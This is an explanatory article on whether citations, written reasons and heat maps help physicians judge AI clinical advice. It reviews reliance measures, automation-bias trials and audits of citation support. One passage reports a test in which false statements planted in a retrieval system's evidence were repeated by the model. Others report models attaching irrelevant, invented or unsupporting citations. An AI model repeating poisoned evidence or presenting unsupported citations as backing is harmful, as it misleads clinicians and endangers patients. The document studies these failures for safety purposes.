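# Does showing supporting evidence help physicians judge AI advice?

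## What decision support shows a physician, and how its effect is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis or treatment. Some products estimate the probability of disease from an image or laboratory values. Newer ones use a large language model, a program that generates text, to answer typed questions. Much of this software also shows supporting evidence, which is any material displayed beside a recommendation to justify it. That evidence might help physicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, or it might only make all advice look more authoritative.

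OpenEvidence, a web service free to health professionals in the United States and Canada, answers medical questions with a summary and a linked reference list. For *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review of the product, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) asked it for "cervical screening guidelines for female patients between the age of 18-30". On 15 April 2026 it returned a report with 13 references, 12 of them American. A month later, the same question on the same account returned 23 references. The reviewers also noticed that answers often assume the physician practises in the United States. If a physician in Toronto reads the April report for a 24-year-old patient, the advice may rest on a real, recent cervical screening guideline that is wrong for that patient.

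The references may protect the physician from error. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, another review of the same product, write that citation links let users verify the information and so reduce the risk of error. Alternatively, physicians may take the presence of a reference list as a sign of quality without reading it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the same two possibilities for explanations of AI advice in general. An explanation may let a person see that the advice makes no sense, or the person may take it as a general sign of competence and follow wrong advice more often.

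Under both expectations, physicians will follow correct advice more readily. The expectations differ only when the advice is wrong.

### What a physician could learn from each kind of evidence

A *cited source* is a study, guideline or textbook passage that the software shows or links as the basis of its recommendation. It is useful as a check because someone other than the software wrote it. A physician who opens it can see which patients it covers, how old it is, and whether it contains the recommendation at all. *Citation support* is the degree to which a source establishes the claim attached to it, rather than just covering the same subject. *Perceived support* is the physician's judgment, which can be mistaken, that the source backs the recommendation. Even when citation support is excellent, the physician cannot tell from the source whether the software passed over a contrary guideline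 or misread the patient's chart.

A *written reason* is a prose argument that the system generates for its recommendation, with or without sources. It shows the physician the premises. If the argument assumes last year's smear was normal but the chart records an abnormal one, the physician can catch the error without leaving the screen. But the same model usually writes both the recommendation and the argument, and a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer.

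A *model explanation* displays what drove the model's output, such as a heat map over an X-ray or a list of influential patient features. The most common technique, as Schemmer and colleagues describe it, assigns each input a number for its influence on the prediction, displayed as a heat map on an image or as highlighted words in a text. A heat map can reveal that a model relied on a label in the corner of the film, but it can't show whether a model that relied on the right patch of lung classified the shadow there correctly.

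A display of any kind gives information about correctness only to the extent that it looks different beside wrong advice than beside right advice. If nine in ten correct answers and nine in ten wrong answers come with an on-topic source, the presence of a source should not change the physician's confidence. Any useful difference has to be in the content, which she must read to find it. Some errors cannot be detected from the content either. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which have no identifiable pattern. If all errors were random, case-by-case judgment would be pointless, and the best policy would be to follow either the human or the machine, whichever is right more often.

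### From MYCIN to linked references

Physicians wanted computer programs to explain their advice long before language models existed. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for severe infections by chaining together several hundred if-then rules. A physician could ask why the program wanted a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it printed the rules it had used. It never entered routine clinical use. *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians about what they wanted from such systems. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated physicians who had not. They rated 15 possible capabilities on a scale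 from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining diagnostic and treatment decisions rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. Based on the survey, Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a system justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive", because physicians would probably reject dogmatic advice. This recommendation was meant to get physicians to accept a system, but a persuasive explanation is useful only when the advice is good. The survey did not test whether explanations help physicians notice a bad recommendation.

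Unlike those of later systems, MYCIN's explanations were a record of the steps that had produced the advice. A language model has no list of rules to print, so developers have turned to retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches documents and then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Philip and Kurian credit this method with overcoming the tendency of language models to make things up, and cite Almanac, a clinical system of this type published in 2024. Physicians can inspect the fetched documents, unlike the model's inner workings, but they still have to compare the answer with the documents because it may not follow from them.

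### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers have often used "trust" to mean several things. In the stricter usage, *trust* is an attitude, what a physician says or feels about the advice. *Reliance* is behaviour, which experimenters measure by whether the physician's decision moves towards the advice. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available. A physician under time pressure may also follow advice they distrust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong.

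*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer a case alone, see the advice, and answer again. They then discard every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell there whether the final answer came from reliance or from the person's own opinion. Two ratios remain:

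- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who perfectly distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice has a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. Someone who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. The framework comes from research on people in general, but it applies unchanged to medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) applies it to physicians who read answers with citations.

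The two-step procedure has two limitations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no independent human answer before the advice arrives, and that people who commit to a first answer may anchor on it. A physician who sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the chart could well be easier to sway than the same physician in a two-step experiment. RAIR and RSR are therefore better for comparing displays than for predicting how often physicians on a ward will make mistakes.

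### When a display helps on balance

The two ratios can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, physicians decide 100 yes-or-no cases. They get 70 right without AI advice, and the AI gets 80 right. One group of physicians then sees only the advice, while a comparable group sees the same advice with sources.

| Physician's first answer | AI advice | Cases | Right at the end, advice alone | Right at the end, advice with sources |
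|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 78 | 81 |

When the sources appear, average accuracy rises from 78% to 81% and RAIR rises from 50% to 80%, but RSR falls from 80% to 50%. The number of patients for whom a physician abandoned a correct decision because of the software's advice rises from two to five. Reporting only average accuracy would make the display look successful and hide this increase.

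The trade has a simple general form. For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues write final accuracy as the share of cases in which the person follows correct advice plus the share in which the person overrides wrong advice. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let *g* be the gain in physicians' accuracy that the display brings among cases where the AI is right, and *h* the loss among cases where it is wrong. The display then changes overall accuracy by

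p·g − (1 − p)·h

and it breaks even where the two terms are equal, at p = h/(g + h). In the example the sources add 6 correct decisions to the 80 cases with right advice, so *g* is 0.075, and they cost 3 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, so *h* is 0.15. The net change is 0.06 − 0.03, the three points in the table. Break-even lies at 0.15/0.225, or an AI accuracy of about 67%. With a weaker AI than that, the same display does harm on average.

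RAIR and RSR each moved by 30 points here, but *h* is twice *g* because the ratios count only the cases where physician and AI disagreed. The physicians were wrong at first in a quarter of the cases with right advice, so the gain *g* is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. They were right at first in half of the cases with wrong advice, so the loss *h* is 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. Because skilled physicians are more often right at first, persuasion can help them in fewer cases and harm them in more.

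The formula simplifies in two ways, first by treating all errors as equally bad. If overturning a correct decision is twice as bad as failing to correct a wrong one, the loss term doubles, the break-even point in the example rises to 80%, and the display has no net benefit. Second, the formula holds *g* and *h* fixed as *p* varies, but people adjust to the quality of the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues review experiments in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on weaker AI. A break-even point from one study is therefore only a rough guide for a tool with a very different error rate.

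### Why trust scores and average accuracy are not enough

People's trust in an AI can stay the same while their use of its advice changes. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a trust questionnaire alone would have shown no effect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, which leaves over four-fifths of the variation unexplained.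 Even with a stronger correlation, higher trust scores would not show that decisions had improved, since following more advice is an improvement only if the additional advice is correct.

Ratings of answer quality have the same limit. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and judged about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. This result is evidence about *p*, but it doesn't show what a physician would have done with the remaining 12%.

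Average accuracy is also misleading because it can rise without any improvement in judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, a person who cannot tell right advice from wrong will be right in 50% of cases when following half of the advice and in 66% when following nine-tenths of it. Any display that pushes people to defer will therefore look helpful if the AI is right more than half the time. Counting how often people follow the advice doesn't measure their judgment either. If the AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who follows exactly seven recommendations can be correct in 40% to 100% of cases, depending on which seven they follow.

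The average also depends on how many wrong answers the experimenter includes. If the AI in the invented example were wrong in half the cases, and the physicians, the display, *g* and *h* stayed the same, the sources would lower accuracy by almost four points instead of raising it by three.

Real experiments, at least one of them with clinicians, have produced the pattern in the table. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals who used AI advice. Explanations made clinicians accept correct advice more often in two of those studies and wrong advice more often in three. One study found both effects, and its clinicians still performed better overall with the explanations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which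 did not test physicians, found that explanations with examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that listed features, and a lower RSR than no explanation. The intervals were wide (the drop in RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6%), so the direction of the effects is more certain than their size. A combined score for appropriate reliance can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised such a score by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, with no sign that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them.

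Few studies report the data the formula needs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 onwards and found 22 studies with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, 20 of which tested novices. There are more studies of clinicians, but their measurements are less exact. Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, but only five measured all three. Only 13 studies separated cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong, which is necessary to calculate *g* or *h*.

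## How physicians weigh automated advice

A physician reading a recommendation usually has an opinion of her own already, and any evidence the software displays can only shift the balance between the two. Psychologists have a standard measure of that balance. In their usual experiment a person estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance towards the advice that the person moves:

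weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician plans to give 20 units of insulin, the software recommends 30, and she orders 23. She moved 3 of the 10 units toward the software's dose, so her weight of advice is 0.3. Ignoring the software would give 0, adopting its dose would give 1, and cutting the dose to 18 would give −0.2. If she and the software agree from the start, the formula divides by zero, so researchers lose those cases, as they do with RAIR and RSR. The measure also doesn't reflect which dose was right, so a weight of 0.3 could be too low (if the patient needed 30 units) or too high (if the patient needed 20).

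### Why people discount advice

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* and found that people typically move around 30% of the way towards the advice they receive. The description of the adviser made the most difference. People moved 32% of the way towards advisers described unfavourably, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those described favourably. The participants' age, gender and culture had no detectable effect.

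Giving advice a weight of only 30% loses a lot of accuracy mainly when the adviser is much better than the person taking the advice. If the software is exactly as accurate as the physician, and their errors are unbiased and unrelated, averaging the two estimates halves her expected squared error, and a 30% weight on the software's estimate cuts it by 42%. If the software's expected squared error is instead a quarter of hers, the best weight is 80%, which cuts her error by 80%, while a 30% weight cuts it by 49%.

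Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, list several possible reasons why people discount advice. People may anchor on their first estimate, be overconfident in it, or know their own reasons but not the adviser's. If the last explanation is correct, showing the adviser's reasons should make people follow the advice more, as developers of decision support hope. However, this could also make people follow incorrect advice more.

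Better information about an adviser's accuracy doesn't seem to stop people from favouring their own judgment. In the experiments of *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people got feedback after every trial, and in one experiment the researchers told them how accurate they and their adviser were. They adjusted sensibly to better and worse advisers but still favoured their own judgment, and on average they missed 13% of the accuracy the advice could have added.

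### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to take advice from a machine that one would take from a person. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite preference, and researchers have found both. In the studies that Pálfi and colleagues review, the weight of human advice rarely approached 0.5 and was often between 0.2 and 0.3. Logg and colleagues measured weights of 0.35 to 0.45 for algorithmic advice in perceptual and forecasting tasks, but only 0.15 to 0.30 among national security professionals. The professionals discounted algorithmic advice just as much on topics outside their field.

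General practitioners were more receptive. Pálfi and colleagues asked British GPs to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer for patients in written vignettes, then showed them the estimate from QCancer, a validated risk calculator, and let them revise their own. On average, the GPs gave the algorithm and their own judgment equal weight, and the algorithm's influence did not fall much when the two estimates were far apart. Yet in an earlier study, in which 15 GPs saw actors playing patients, experienced GPs said they ignored such an algorithm whenever it conflicted with their own view. Doctors may therefore not report accurately how they use advice.

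### Following wrong advice

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) found the same gap between opinion and behaviour, with more serious consequences. In *Do as AI say*, they gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. For every participant, six of the suggestions were accurate and two were inaccurate. Human experts wrote all of them, but half of the participants read that they came from an AI system and the other half that they came from an experienced radiologist.

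Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. Labeling the advice as AI-produced had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy for radiologists or the other physicians, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists performed 40.10% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 37.53% better. Nobody diagnosed the films without advice, so these differences combine the help from accurate advice with the harm from inaccurate advice.

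Gaube and colleagues also report that 27.54% of radiologists and 41.73% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while 28.26% and 17.32%, respectively, were never misled. Each participant saw only two wrong recommendations, so these figures do not show that doctors divide into gullible and critical types. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, about a quarter would be misled twice and a quarter never, which is close to the result. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

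*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

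Both of these experiments predate the use of language models on the ward, and in both the researchers invented the advice or its source. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences, that used a real chatbot. All 44 participants were physicians registered in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so the trial's designers had reason to expect them to be careful. (The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 enrolled.) Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional resources.

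The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations and the other 22 to see recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

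| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The first-choice measure gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one, according to MedPath, a site that copies trial registrations.

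These averages understate the effect of an individual error because half of the second group's cases had no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three would be about 28 points in reasoning and 37 in first-choice accuracy. That assumption may be wrong, since a physician who notices one bad recommendation may start doubting the good ones.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians who saw errors did worse than they would have alone, only that they did worse than colleagues who saw good advice. Some of the 14-point difference may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled. Because the errors were planted, the trial also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes mistakes. But it does show that a course on critical evaluation was not enough to protect physicians from the errors, even though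 they were free to ignore the software. The same team has since tested a nudge as a further safeguard.

### Ignoring correct advice

The opposite error gets less attention, perhaps because it leaves the physician no worse off than before, but it can be very common. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran a web study with 223 German dermatologists between June and September 2023. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale, and could then revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80% accurate and set it to misclassify five of the 24 images.

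| Dermatologist's first answer | AI advice | Cases | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,853 | 2,847 |
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 139 |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 487 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 546 | 3 |
| All cases | | 5,352 | 3,476 |

RAIR was 139 of 1,384, or 10.04%, and RSR was 487 of 569, or 85.6%. The dermatologists were right in about 64% of cases before the advice and 65% after it. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right in 79%. Correct advice raised their accuracy by about three points, and wrong advice lowered it by about seven. By the break-even formula, this modest influence would have lowered their accuracy overall if the AI had been right less than about 69% of the time.

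The scoring somewhat exaggerates physicians' stubbornness, because ordinary discounting of advice can look like complete disregard when the decision is yes-or-no. Suppose a dermatologist first rates a malignant lesion at 20, sees an AI rating of 80 and moves 30% of the way, which is a usual amount. Her final rating of 38 still counts as benign, so her response is scored as a refusal under RAIR. However, the average weight of advice in this study was only about 0.1, well below what psychologists find elsewhere.

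Physicians also left good advice from language models unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, report a randomized trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The physicians may have discounted its answers, or they may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. The trial dates from an early generation of medical chatbots, so it is evidence about how physicians behaved when they first encountered them.

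Something similar happened with two systems used in hospitals, one for preventing blood clots in children and one for emergency triage. Jackson and colleagues write that clinicians rejected the recommendations that conflicted with their initial judgment, so the software did not change patient outcomes.

Physicians can be much more willing to switch than Küper's dermatologists were. In a newer study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then saw a language model's answer with citations. Their RAIR was 64.3%, over six times that of Küper's dermatologists, and their RSR was 64.6%. The difference can't be attributed to the citations, because the newer study also used written multiple-choice questions instead of images, a chatbot instead of a classifier, and a clear choice between answers instead of a sliding scale.

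### Changing the advice instead of accepting or rejecting it

Treatment decisions often have more than two possible answers, and a physician can use a recommendation as a starting point. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 228 critical care physicians in the United States, conducted in late 2025. For up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, each physician chose a treatment from a grid that combined amounts of intravenous fluid with doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had scored every option beforehand.

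The AI performed poorly on these cases. Physicians who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. This improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), but unlike in the X-ray and mammogram experiments, there was no sign that bad advice made physicians' choices worse.

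They did not achieve this by spotting and rejecting bad recommendations. Physicians chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the advice, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. The difference came from how often they chose treatments next to the recommended one on the grid. When the recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring treatment less often than those who did not (21.3% against 48.7%). When it was poor, they chose one more often (38.8% against 25.5%), although that increase could be due to chance. Treatments neighbouring a poor recommendation were also optimal far more often than those further away.

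Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and suggest that a recommendation makes physicians reconsider the case. The evidence for this explanation is limited, since it includes written comments from only seven participants. If the explanation is right, RAIR and RSR don't measure a useful effect of advice, because both ratios are calculated as if every decision were a choice between the physician's first answer and the AI's.

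### What shifts the weight

In an experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe, people who learned from feedback that their adviser was poor gave its advice a weight of 0.26, while those with a good adviser gave 0.52. Giving a good adviser more weight is sensible on average, but trust earned on one case carries over to the next. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment may have made the later wrong ones more convincing, although there was no comparison group to confirm this. A stated accuracy rate may influence people less than experience with the system. The dermatologists in Küper's study knew that the AI was right 80% of the time, but they hardly changed their judgments.

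Senior physicians tend to follow AI advice less often, though not in every study. Jackson and colleagues reviewed ten studies of clinicians' actions. Five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies found experts less likely to follow incorrect advice. AI support helped experts and non-experts about equally in nine studies, non-experts more in six and experts more in two. Experts who resist wrong advice also resist correct advice. Küper and colleagues found this pattern among dermatologists, whose RAIR fell slightly and RSR rose slightly with years of practice. Their accuracy rose by about one point whether they had more or less than five years of experience.

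*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to people's confidence in their first answer combined with little trust in the advice. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians who were less sure of their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's, and in another, more self-confident clinicians were less susceptible to wrong advice. Relying on confidence helps only if physicians are less confident when they are wrong. Participants in the X-ray experiment were less confident, on average, when they were wrong, so doubt about a diagnosis has some value as a warning.

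*Task difficulty.* Bailey and colleagues found that people took more advice on uncertain or subjective questions when they knew little about the adviser. Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients before their experiment. Its recommendations compared well with the treating clinicians' decisions overall, but lost that advantage in patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems and in those whose reasonable treatments varied widely. There was no similar drop in patients who were simply sicker. Doctors could therefore rely more on the software in confusing cases, where its advice may be worse than its average accuracy suggests.

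There is less evidence on time pressure. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians working without AI diagnosed worse under a time limit, but that those with AI support relied on it enough to perform as well as colleagues in the control group. Hurried physicians can benefit from relying on good software, but using it to save time leaves them less opportunity to notice an error.

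### Whether physicians can tell correct advice from incorrect advice

These factors change how much advice physicians take, but appropriate reliance also requires them to take more of it when it is right. Jackson and colleagues found that incorrect advice reduced performance in nine of the ten studies that examined it, and they conclude that clinicians at all levels of experience often cannot reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In some of the same studies, though, physicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, or felt less confident after seeing wrong advice. Trust is also roughly calibrated across groups, since the experienced clinicians who need the software least tend to trust it least, but that doesn't help an individual physician decide whether a particular recommendation is wrong.

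The sum of RAIR and RSR offers a quick test of this ability. It is 100% for anyone who switches to the AI's answer equally often whether that answer is right or wrong, no matter how often they switch. For the dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues, it was 95.6%. They abandoned 14.4% of their correct answers after wrong advice and corrected 10.0% of their wrong answers after right advice. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong. Moving into that range was enough to lose a correct answer, but a dermatologist who started on the wrong side had to cross the whole range to gain one. The average weight of advice was slightly greater for correct advice, so the dermatologists showed some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but very little.

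The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues had a total of 128.9%, so they could tell right from wrong advice to a useful degree, though they were far from the 200% of a perfect judge. They all saw cited sources, so the total cannot show whether the sources improved their judgment or the wrong answers were easier to recognise.

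## Whether the cited sources support the recommendation

A citation can help expose a wrong answer only if the source is relevant to the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A reference list usually establishes only that the source exists.

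### How a system produces a cited answer

Suppose a physician asks whether a woman with high blood pressure who is ten weeks pregnant should take aspirin. If the system uses retrieval-augmented generation, an error at any step from the question to the finished answer can result in a claim that the cited source doesn't support.

The software first turns the question into a search query. *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers* describes how teams did this at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, a public evaluation of search systems. They built queries from the question and its background, and could add related terms. If the query omits the word "pregnant", the search may return trials of aspirin for heart disease, and the answer may describe those trials accurately even though they don't address the question.

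The most common way to search the sources, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, is to cut the texts into chunks and place each chunk in a vector space, where passages with similar meanings lie close together. The conference teams mostly matched words instead. Their index covered the titles and abstracts of 20.7 million PubMed records, up to about the end of 2023, so it could not return a 2025 guideline or match a dose that appears only in the body of a paper. Both methods select text that resembles the question, so a trial of aspirin against pre-eclampsia matches equally well whether or not aspirin worked.

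The software then ranks the results and passes only the top few to the model. If a contrary trial ranks just below the cut-off, the model's answer cannot include it. The passages the model does receive may be missing the heading that identifies which patients they cover.

The cited sources may also be wrong. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues tested the effect of such errors in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) by inserting 15 false statements into the evidence behind their own system for rare neuromuscular diseases. The model still gave the correct information in 12 cases and a mixture of correct and false information in one. In the other two it repeated the false statement. One of these was that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for which they are standard treatment.

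When the model writes the answer, it can add details that are not in the passage it cites. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the question above. A model advised counselling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The guideline sentence it quoted covers the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start, so a physician couldn't use it to check whether a patient at ten weeks should start now or wait.

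Finally, the system has to attach each citation to a claim. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one model tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader can't tell which sentence they belong to. Ahmed and colleagues built a system whose model worked entirely from referenced statements, yet only 37% of the claims in its answers had their own citation.

### Invented sources and sources on other subjects

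Language models cite very badly when they work from memory, without searching. Ahmed and colleagues gave models 36 scenarios about easily confused neuromuscular diseases and looked up every PubMed identifier (the number PubMed assigns to a paper) in the answers. Four models that weren't told to cite produced no relevant identifiers. Three models that had to cite an identifier for every claim produced hundreds, most of them useless. Of the 577 identifiers from Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three, only 15.3% led to papers on neuromuscular disease, while 78.9% led to papers in unrelated fields and 5.9% led nowhere. A neurologist who only checks that the number exists will therefore usually find a real paper and feel reassured. The 15.3% is also a generous measure of support, since any paper on neuromuscular disease counted as relevant.

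Searching before answering seems to remove most invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, gave OpenEvidence 150 standardised prompts and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They could not confirm any as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals. The audit did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's claims, which would have taken far more work at about 33 references per answer. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 evaluations, also reports that the product avoided fabricated citations, but lists "interpretive errors despite accurate citations" among its limitations.

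A citation can also be genuine but too vague to use. *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with a retrieval-based chatbot on ten cancer cases. In the trial, 28% of ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated, and 83% lacked a specific section. If a citation refers to an entire guideline, the physician has to find the relevant sentence herself.

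Genuine papers can contain invented references. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) describes an audit in The Lancet that found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 biomedical papers. These were a tiny share of the 97.1 million references the auditors verified, but the rate had grown more than 12-fold since 2023.

### Relevant sources that do not establish the claim

The problem is harder to notice when a source covers the right disease and drug but doesn't establish the claim. SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline, was an early attempt to measure this on a large scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, it generates medical questions like those people ask on health forums, collects a model's answers and sources, splits each answer into statements, and checks every statement against the sources. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to seven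 models in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, using 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some contradicted them. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

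The two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but slightly over half of all answers were. A physician who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has some reason to distrust the rest of it.

"Not fully supported" is a strict standard, since one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. Ahmed and colleagues cite SourceCheckup as finding that 50–90% of responses were "unsupported", which is a stronger claim than Wu and colleagues' "not fully supported". Ahmed and colleagues also audited 200 claims from their own system. The abstract of the cited paper directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the rest, the abstract covered the same topic but did not state the claim. They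 report this as 99% "claim-support agreement", which counts every on-topic abstract as support. The full papers may back more of the claims than the abstracts do.

Zhang and colleagues ran a different test on newer models. They generated 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, gave 14 models the same retrieved sections, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every clinical claim. Software then checked that each quotation was really in the guideline, and a language model judged whether the quotation alone supported the whole claim. Finally, for claims with only partial support, the language model searched the sections the answering model had been given for the missing evidence. The results for seven of the models, as percentages of all their claims, were:

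| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supports | Claims fully supported after searching the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
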